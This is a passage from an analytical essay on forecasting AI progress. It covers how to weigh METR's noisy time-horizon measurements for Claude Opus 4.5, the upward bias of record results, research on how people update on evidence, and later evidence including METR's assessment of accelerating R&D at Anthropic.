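If the prediction is 200 minutes with an assumed log SD of 0.35, and METR's estimate is 289 minutes with a log SD of 0.6, then METR's estimate gets a weight of 0.1225/0.4825, or about 0.25. The forecast moves a quarter of the way from 200 to 289 on the logarithmic scale, to about 220 minutes. The revised forecast has a log SD of 0.30, which gives a 95% range of roughly 120 to 400 minutes.

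Other assumptions about the two errors give other answers:

| Log SD of the prediction | Measurement log SD 0.3 | Measurement log SD 0.45 | Measurement log SD 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 224 minutes | 213 minutes | 207 minutes |
| 0.35 | 247 minutes | 230 minutes | 220 minutes |
| 0.5 | 262 minutes | 245 minutes | 233 minutes |
| 0.75 | 275 minutes | 262 minutes | 250 minutes |

METR's published interval gives a rough value for the measurement error, so a forecaster in December should have used the last column. Choosing the row is a matter of judgement. A forecaster who trusted the prediction a great deal would estimate 207 minutes, and one who thought it little better than a guess would estimate 250.

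Index-based predictions have missed METR's results by a log SD of about 0.5, but those misses include METR's own measurement error. The formula uses only the prediction's error relative to the *true* horizon, which should be smaller, so 0.35 is a reasonable assumption, though nobody can check it directly.

With his range of 190 to 210 minutes, the forecaster gives METR's 50% horizon almost no weight. To start at 200 and stay at or below 210, he would need a log SD of about 0.23 or less for his prediction, which means expecting such predictions to be within a factor of 1.6 of the truth 19 times out of 20. The record of index-based predictions gives little reason to expect that accuracy, so he probably should have moved his estimate a little further toward METR's.

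The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. This is roughly true if the prediction is based on SWE-bench, but not if it is based on earlier Claude models' horizons, because METR measured those on the same tasks. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the weight on METR's figure would fall from 25% to 6%, and the estimate would be 205 minutes. A high reading would then partly indicate that the tasks suit Claude models, which would make the prediction too high as well.

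### Why records tend to be too high

People pay most attention to METR's records, and a record is more likely than other results to be an overestimate. Suppose that five models all have a true horizon of 200 minutes, and METR measures each one independently with a log SD of 0.3. The highest of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the centre, so the best reading would typically be

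200 × e^(1.16 × 0.3) ≈ 283 minutes

METR would announce a record about 40% above the true value despite making no mistakes. The highest measurement would typically be 237 minutes with two models and 317 minutes with ten.

Shared errors reduce the effect, because they move all five readings together. Only the part of the error that differs between models affects which reading is highest, and its standard deviation is √(1 − r) times that of the total error, where r is the correlation between the errors. At a correlation of 0.8, the highest of the five readings falls from 283 minutes to 234. With METR's larger log SD of 0.6, it would be 402 minutes if the errors were independent and 273 at a correlation of 0.8.

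These figures overstate the problem for Opus 4.5 because they assume five equally good models, which is close to the worst case. A model that really is far ahead usually sets the record through ability rather than luck, so its score is only slightly biased.

The same bias affects trend lines, because METR fits them only to the models that set records, which are 17 of the 33 with a horizon on TH1. The error in those models' horizon estimates has also grown, from a log SD of about 0.31 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.62 for Opus 4.5. The newest estimates could therefore be the most inflated, which would make progress look faster than it was.

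A forecaster who has already shrunk a record score towards a sound prediction for that model shouldn't lower it further because it is a record. The luckiest scores tend to be the ones furthest above their predictions, and shrinkage already lowers those the most. Mainly, it is people who take each record at face value who risk overestimating the model.

### The model's level and the trend

A forecaster also has to decide whether a surprising result changes the estimate of one model's ability or of how fast all models are improving. Changing the second estimate affects the forecast much more. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, 402 days before the end of 2026. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the best model's horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 15 hours if Opus 4.5's horizon was really 220 minutes, and about 20 hours if it was 289 minutes. If the horizon instead doubles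 every 106 days, as it did from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, it would be about 66 hours.

A small example with four models from 2025 shows how weakly one model supports a new trend. The models are Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August) and Opus 4.5. The table shows straight-line fits to the logarithm of their horizons by release date, with and without Opus 4.5, for both TH1 and TH1.1, the revised suite that METR introduced in January 2026.

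| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizons of the first three models | 56, 94 and 138 minutes | 60, 121 and 214 minutes |
| Doubling time without Opus 4.5 | 135 days | 95 days |
| Horizon this predicts for Opus 4.5 | 254 minutes | 504 minutes |
| METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time with Opus 4.5 | 124 days | 120 days |

Adding Opus 4.5 makes progress look faster on TH1 but slower on TH1.1, even though the model's own horizon is longer on TH1.1. METR's revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%, so Opus 4.5 no longer stood out.

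The last model in a short series strongly affects the slope. If the other three TH1 horizons are held fixed, moving Opus 4.5 from the bottom of its confidence interval to the top changes the doubling time from 299 days to 65. At the shrunken estimate of 220 minutes, the doubling time would be 148 days, which is longer than it is without the model. Horizons were rising quickly enough across the three earlier models to make 289 minutes unremarkable.

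A longer series is steadier but still uncertain. For models since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time is 129 to 211 days on TH1 and 107 to 161 days on TH1.1. The intervals overlap, but because the suites share many tasks, their overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if the suites were independent.

A change of suite can also affect forecasts about AI in general. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One author's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The stated reasons include new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and the switch to TH1.1. It would be useful to know how much each contributed, because the switch only re-measured existing models.

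### How people weigh evidence

In December, the forecaster complained that people were updating too much on one result. The psychologists Griffin and Tversky (2012) studied when people do this in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, first published in 1992. They argue that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, which is how reliable it is. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where strength is the warmth of the letter and weight is the credibility of its writer.

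They tested this with samples of different sizes, using a problem for which a formula gives the right answer. Suppose a coin is biased 60 to 40, but we don't know towards which side. Four heads in 5 spins and 10 heads in 17 spins are equally good evidence that it favours heads, because each sample has three more heads than tails. Either sample makes a bias towards heads 77% likely. But participants were overconfident when a small sample was lopsided and underconfident when a large sample was only slightly lopsided.

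Another experiment tested predictions about people instead of samples. Students who didn't know each other talked for five minutes, then predicted their own and their partner's choices in a game where players could cooperate or compete for money. The conversation gave them strong impressions of their partners but little information. They were about as confident in their predictions about their partners (83%) as about themselves (84%), but they were right only 68% of the time about their partners, compared with 81% about themselves.

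Tversky also describes an earlier study in which people failed to shrink their predictions toward the average. One group read short descriptions of college students and judged how favourable each description was compared with the rest of the class. A second group predicted how the students' grades would rank. The second group should have given answers closer to the average, since a short description is weak evidence of grades, but the two groups' answers were essentially the same.

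METR's December result was a record, but its interval was very wide. In Griffin and Tversky's terms, it had high strength and low weight, a combination they argue makes people overconfident.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, explain the pattern differently, arguing that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but not how far. They therefore adjust them by a moderate amount, which is too much for weak news and too little for strong news.

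In the first experiment, 500 participants saw one card from either a green or a purple deck and estimated the chance that it came from each. The decks had different shares of spades and diamonds, and changing those shares made the card stronger or weaker evidence. Earlier experiments of this type had never used a single card that was such weak evidence that the more likely deck had below a 60% chance, which may be why most of them found only underreaction.

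The working-paper version by Augenblick and colleagues tested 16 strengths of evidence. If S is the true strength (the logarithm of the odds ratio), participants behaved on average as if it were

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

According to this formula, a card that should raise a probability from 50% to 51% raises it to about 52%, so people treat very weak evidence as roughly twice as strong as it is. A card that should raise it to 90% raises it only to about 83%. People overreact to cards that should raise the probability to less than 64% and underreact to stronger ones. Participants who did better on a short test of careful reasoning and those with more practice at the task made smaller errors in both directions.

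Three further settings gave similar results:

- **Basketball fans.** Another 500 participants estimated a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket means little, and underreacted in the fourth.
- **Sports betting.** The data covered more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 events. Prices moved too much early on and too little near the end.
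- **Stock options.** Over roughly 20 years, prices implied too much movement in beliefs about the S&P 500 index when the outcome was months away. Within two weeks of the outcome, the excess disappeared or reversed.

Nobody knows what the right probability was at each moment in the two markets, so Augenblick and colleagues used a property of correct updating. Changes in belief should reflect learning, so the sum of the squared changes should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p) for a probability p. Beliefs that swing back and forth without becoming more certain are a sign of overreaction.

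These effects alone are too small to explain much overreaction to METR's result. The measurement favoured 289 minutes over 200 by only about 1.2 to 1, which should move someone who starts at 50% to 55%. The card formula predicts a move to 56%. A reader who became nearly certain of a jump probably never realised how weak the evidence was, which fits Griffin and Tversky's explanation better. Unlike the card players, who knew exactly what was in each deck, a reader of METR's chart has to work out the strength of the evidence from the error bar.

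The pattern isn't universal either. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue that people neglect several features of a situation at once, which can lead them to overreact to strong signals as well as weak ones. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that participants underreacted to news when inferring the present state of something, but overreacted to the same sort of news when revising a forecast. If that carries over to AI, people may revise their estimate of Opus 4.5's ability too little and their forecast of the trend too much.

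### When the surprises keep coming

Caution about single results can leave a forecast too low, and recent forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year, when the best so far was 1.5 hours as the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

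The new result had passed only the public's median forecast, but most of the growth that the experts had expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling time of about seven months. METR had originally measured that pace for 50% horizons, but its more recent data showed faster growth. The new figure was also a record, and records tend to be biased upward, so the panels may have been less wrong than it suggests.

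Their longer-range answers imply even slower progress. The median expert expected an AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in 2027, so the median expert seems to have expected a marked slowdown soon after 2026.

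One participant in the December discussion of Opus 4.5 had been even more pessimistic, betting that horizons would level off before reaching eight hours. The 289-minute result was still well short of that, but the participant admitted being wrong and expected to lose the bet. This was sensible despite the noise in the result, because horizons were still rising quickly. Even the shrunken estimate of 220 minutes was far above Opus 4's 86 minutes six months earlier.

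A forecaster can fall behind by treating each surprise correctly on its own but never looking at them together. Suppose that horizons double every four months, but the forecaster assumes they double every seven. A new model arrives every two months, and each time the forecaster moves the forecast a quarter of the way towards METR's figure but doesn't change the assumed doubling time. Between models, the true horizon grows by half a doubling and the forecast by two sevenths of one, so the forecast falls about 0.21 doublings further behind. The gap widens until it reaches about 0.86 doublings, when correcting a quarter of it only offsets the growth between models. From then on, each new model's true horizon is about 1.8 times what the forecaster expects.

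The forecaster could put each of these surprises down to chance, because with log SDs of 0.35 and 0.6, a factor of 1.8 is only about 0.9 standard errors. If the errors were independent, six such surprises in a row would together be 2.1 standard errors from the forecaster's trend. Errors that the models share would weaken this evidence, but the pattern would still deserve attention. A forecaster who ignored every surprise would do worse, since after two years the true horizon would be about six times the forecast.

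People seem to find this kind of addition difficult. In the card experiments, participants who saw three cards at once didn't react enough to the number of cards. Piccione and Rubinstein's *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* likewise finds that people don't recognise that two weak signs of a rare event are together strong evidence. For example, if an event has a 5% chance and a sign of it is four times as likely when the event is real as when it isn't, one sign raises the chance to 17%, and two independent signs raise it to 46%.

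In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex were both well above expectations, but that this "isn't that much of an update by itself", because some models are bound to be large jumps. Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations as well, and OpenAI's next two models probably did too. These repeated surprises were one of several reasons the forecaster raised the probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%.

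The same forecaster had moved the other way in 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) lowered the probability for the same date from about 25% to 15%. Counting the latest figure as 30%, the squared changes add up to about 0.03, while uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), rose slightly from 0.19 to 0.21. In the test that Augenblick and colleagues applied to markets, movement greater than the reduction in uncertainty is a sign of overreaction. But the test only holds on average, so two revisions can't show that a forecaster overreacts. Someone with a record of many forecasts could use it to check whether they habitually do.

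A simpler check is to count how many new models beat their predictions. If the trend is right, about half should, and five in a row should do so only 3% of the time. The count has to include every model with a prediction, not just the ones that made news. Records are more likely than other results to be above their predictions, so a list of records will look like an acceleration even when there isn't one.

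### Writing the test down beforehand

After a result is in, it's easy to find confirmation for either view. Griffin, in *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence*, illustrates this with experiments on "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see distant places. Two psychologists, Marks and Kammann, ran 35 studies in which judges tried to match people's descriptions to the places they were supposed to have seen. The judges were convinced they had found strong matches, but the results were never statistically significant. Almost any description fits almost any place in some respects, and people notice what fits. Griffin says this is why scientists set their criteria for success before they collect data.

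A forecaster can do the same by writing down what each explanation predicts for the next models. In December 2025, there were roughly two explanations. In the first, Opus 4.5's true horizon was 200 minutes and horizons were doubling every five months, so a leading model released six months later should have a horizon of about 7.7 hours. In the second, its true horizon was 289 minutes and horizons were doubling every three and a half months, which gives 15.8 hours. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 11 hours, so the forecaster could commit to the faster trend if the later result was above that and to the slower one if it was below.

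With a measurement log SD of 0.6, that rule would give the wrong answer about 27% of the time. Averaging the logarithms of three models' results would lower this to 15% if their errors were independent. The note should specify how many models will count and how to choose them, for example the next flagship from each of three companies. Choosing the best three results later would bring back the bias towards records. The note should also specify what happens if METR changes its tasks or if the new models are too good for the suite to measure.

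A rule like this prevents someone who believed in a jump from switching to a more favorable benchmark if the next horizons are disappointing, and prevents someone who blamed chance from doing so again after the agreed number of high results. The forecaster can still adjust the forecast before the question is settled, because shrinkage gives a reasonable estimate in the meantime.

*METR Time Horizons* came close to committing in advance to what would count as a slowdown. When a commenter suggested that the 80% horizons already showed one, the author preferred to wait until METR had measured the models released in February 2026 and the generation after them. This settled which models would count, but not how slow their progress would have to be.

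## How the verdicts held up under later measurement

METR published a second estimate for Opus 4.5 about a month after the first, and over the next year it measured several of the model's successors. By the end of 2026, there was much more evidence on whether 289 minutes had been too high and whether progress had sped up.

### Opus 4.5 on the new tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 of the rest, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or a model could easily cheat. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more grew from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The log SD fell from 0.62 to 0.37.

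The forecaster's 200 minutes looks worse after the re-measurement. A log-normal fit to the new interval puts it at about the 6th percentile, down from the 16th. But most other models' horizons also rose on TH1.1, so minutes on the two versions aren't quite comparable, and his claim was really about how far Opus 4.5 was ahead of other models. On TH1, 200 minutes was 2.3 times Opus 4's horizon, and the same multiple on TH1.1 is 235 minutes. The table shows this conversion using each of the four other 2025 models that METR re-measured.

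| Model | Horizon in minutes, TH1 and TH1.1 | Opus 4.5's lead, TH1 and TH1.1 | The forecaster's 200 minutes, converted | Percentile in the new interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56, 60 | 5.2×, 5.3× | 214 | 9th |
| Opus 4 | 86, 101 | 3.4×, 3.2× | 235 | 14th |
| o3 | 94, 121 | 3.1×, 2.6× | 257 | 20th |
| GPT-5 | 138, 214 | 2.1×, 1.5× | 310 | 37th |

Opus 4 is the natural standard because the forecaster started his projection from it. His estimate was low by that standard, though well inside the interval, and almost exactly right when measured against GPT-5.

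METR's regularisation correction of March 2026 also affected these figures. If it lowered Opus 4.5's figure by the maximum 20%, to 256 minutes, and left Opus 4's unchanged, the lead over Opus 4 would be 2.5 times instead of 3.2, and the converted estimate of 235 minutes would be at the 31st percentile. The forecaster's range of 190 to 210 minutes corresponds to a lead of 2.2 to 2.4 times, just below the range the re-measurement supports. The shrunken estimate of 220 minutes corresponds to a lead of 2.6 times, which is inside that range.

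If luck with the tasks had inflated the December result, new tasks should have lowered it relative to other models. Opus 4.5's lead did shrink somewhat, falling against three of the four models and by 12% on average across all four. METR had also run Opus 4.5, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the old tasks with Inspect, so we can separate the effect of changing the tasks from the effect of changing the software. In that comparison, the lead over o3 fell from 3.5 times on the old tasks to 2.6 times on the new suite, but the lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 4.6 times to 5.3 times.

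This was not a severe test either, because about two thirds of the TH1.1 tasks came from TH1, and much of any luck in the earlier result would have carried over. A larger share of the long tasks was new, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest. The new result favours 320 minutes over the converted 235 by about 1.4 to 1, which is still weak evidence.

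METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were not among them, so nobody can repeat the Sonnet-rate calculation on TH1.1 or check the lead that had made Opus 4.5 the record-holder. Opus 4.5's improvement over Opus 4 is now secure, because the gap would be 2.5 standard errors even if the two models' errors were independent, compared with 1.7 on TH1.

The forecaster had also predicted, based on the mix of tasks in METR's suite, that GPT-5.2 would get a high 50% horizon, and it did. In April 2026, Lee reported that Opus 4.6's 12 hours was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which puts GPT-5.2 at about 6 hours. A second company's model had matched or beaten Opus 4.5 within weeks of its release. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.5 just had a lucky run of attempts, but it doesn't show whether the gain was real or the tasks suited all the newest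 models.

### The pace after December

Progress looked faster on TH1.1, where the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, down from 109 on TH1. Re-measuring old models can change a trend as much as measuring new ones. For example, METR lowered its estimate for the first version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. There were 5.7 doublings between that model and Opus 4.5 on TH1, and 6.5 on TH1.1. About four fifths of the increase came from GPT-4's lower estimate. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend.

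The next models are better evidence. If chance explained the December result (200 minutes, doubling every five months), a leading model at the end of February should have had a horizon of about 5 hours. If the jump was real (289 minutes, doubling every three and a half months), the horizon should have been about 9 hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval includes both predictions, so the result favours the faster trend by only about 2 to 1. But METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, above 16 hours. A forecaster who had set 11 hours in advance as the dividing line between the two trends for a leading model in May would have had to accept the faster one.

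METR's measurements become unreliable at about that point, so horizons on TH1.1 couldn't show whether the pace continued.

### Inside Anthropic

METR took a different approach in its next study of the question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

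METR estimated that Anthropic's internal composite index, the AECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using other evidence as well, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

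As with METR's horizons, the narrower interval leaves out some sources of error. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

#### One step or a steeper slope

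Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026.

These models affect the conclusion as well as the exact figure. The blogger thezvi writes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same. A commenter on *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* made a similar case in the spring, arguing that Opus 4.7 had continued the old linear trend and that moving to a larger class of model could bring a one-time gain on the index.

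Suppose the index had been rising by one point a month, and the rate increased to 1.9 points a month in October 2025. By April 2026, the newest model would be 5.4 points above the old trend, just as it would be after a single jump of 5.4 points that month. By October 2026, the faster rate would have put the newest model 10.8 points above the old trend, while a single jump would still leave it only 5.4 points above. Measurements from late in the year can therefore distinguish the two explanations, and METR had them because it could include Anthropic's internal models.

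The distinction matters more for forecasts than for describing the past year. In this example, even the single jump raises the year's total gain to about 1.45 times the old yearly gain, but growth would return to one point a month the next year.

Model size could still account for part of the gain. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better successors), relays an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run and that, after allowing for a one-off jump from that, the remaining trend is about 1.4 times the old rate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, and the reply doesn't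 address Ord's point about the scores.

METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the gap, it suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. The ratio divides the later rate of progress by the earlier one, so it is sensitive to the earlier period. If the rate before October 2025 was a quarter below normal, a true acceleration of 1.4 would appear as almost 1.9. Rodriguez reports that an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, checked the catching-up explanation against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

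The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, since most of the alternative estimates are above 1. The evidence for a doubling is weaker, at least for anyone who can see only the public part of it.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

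A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines Anthropic's earlier public claim, made in August, that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. One of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds is two years of progress in one. METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate one leading indicator and got 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either, and METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in a later stock-market filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

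METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is more speculative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Whatever the cause, Anthropic's index could have risen faster without a change in what Opus 4.5 could do when METR tested it.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

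On 20 November, METR tested public models again, this time on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This is evidence against the idea that the rapid growth of 2025 came from a few lucky results near the top of the old suite.

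Progress was less impressive on tasks that need judgment. Models designed evaluations that METR's staff didn't find useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as it does for a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

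These results are weak evidence about how fast judgment is improving, because poor scores in one round of testing show only that ability was low at the time. To measure the rate of improvement, METR would need to repeat the tasks on later models.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR's horizons, the ECI and the AECI all rely mainly on tasks that are easy to mark, and agreement between them can't reveal a weakness they share. The strongest objection to reading them as measures of useful ability rests on this. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares them with records of work inside AI companies. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He therefore finds that horizons projected from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times too long. The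 original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, was off by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this gap arises because METR defines task length as the time a generally skilled programmer would take. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume that their own experts do the work, a tenfold adjustment would leave gaps of only about three to four times. Naam is also criticising projections beyond the range that METR could measure reliably, so the gaps include any error in those projections.

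He argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This depends heavily on the choice of success rate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. We can put a curve like METR's through these figures, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale:

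| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

The 80% row is especially rough because it extends the curve far below two hours. Still, the same data can show quick progress or very little, because agents got much better at difficult tasks they had usually failed but remained unreliable on fairly short ones. Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern in December 2025, with a record 50% horizon and an ordinary 80% horizon.

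Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. A company's horizon will therefore change if its researchers give agents different work, even if the agents don't improve.

Rodriguez replies that easy-to-mark tests can also understate progress. She cites METR's observation that AI's maths scores hadn't started rising much faster, even as AI was helping to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR likewise says its estimate may be too high because the AECI focuses on checkable tasks, or too low because the index seems to have sometimes lagged behind real-world effects.

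Naam's objection is persuasive against treating a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of a researcher's job. It has little bearing on whether METR overestimated Opus 4.5 on the kind of task it tests, or on whether Anthropic's models were improving faster on such tasks than before. Even if the horizon is 33 times too long as a guide to real work, it can still rise faster when models improve faster.

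### Being right and being justified

By November 2026, people who had inferred an acceleration from Opus 4.5's horizon looked mostly right about the trend, but that doesn't mean one horizon had justified the inference. METR's December result favoured 289 minutes over 200 by only about 1.2 to 1. With a different draw of tasks, METR would have got 200 minutes or less about one time in five, and the same readers might then have concluded that progress was slowing.

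The forecaster's record is mixed by the same standard. His complaint that people were updating too much on one result holds up, because it depended only on how noisy that result was. His estimate for Opus 4.5 was probably a little low. The five-to-six-month doubling time he derived from it looks too long for later models, although he presented it as what his numbers implied for Opus 4.5, not as a forecast for 2026.

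METR's Anthropic report then caused large revisions to forecasts too. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. thezvi largely agrees with the direction of the revisions but thinks many people were making up for earlier failures to update, and asks whether they should be so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph.

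The report deserved more weight than Opus 4.5's horizon did because it drew on many models and several kinds of evidence. But METR's lower figure of 1.3 is the top of Greenblatt's range, so how wrong he was depends largely on how much one trusts the evidence that Anthropic removed.

A correct conclusion can still have been a bad forecast. Suppose one person in December was certain that progress had accelerated, while another moved from 50% to 55%, as the evidence warranted. If the penalty is the square of the error in each person's probability, the certain forecaster's penalty is 0 if progress had accelerated and 1 if it hadn't, while the cautious forecaster's is about 0.20 or 0.30. The certain forecaster did better in the end. But at the 55% chance that the evidence supported, the expected penalty was 0.45 for the certain forecaster and about 0.25 for the cautious one.
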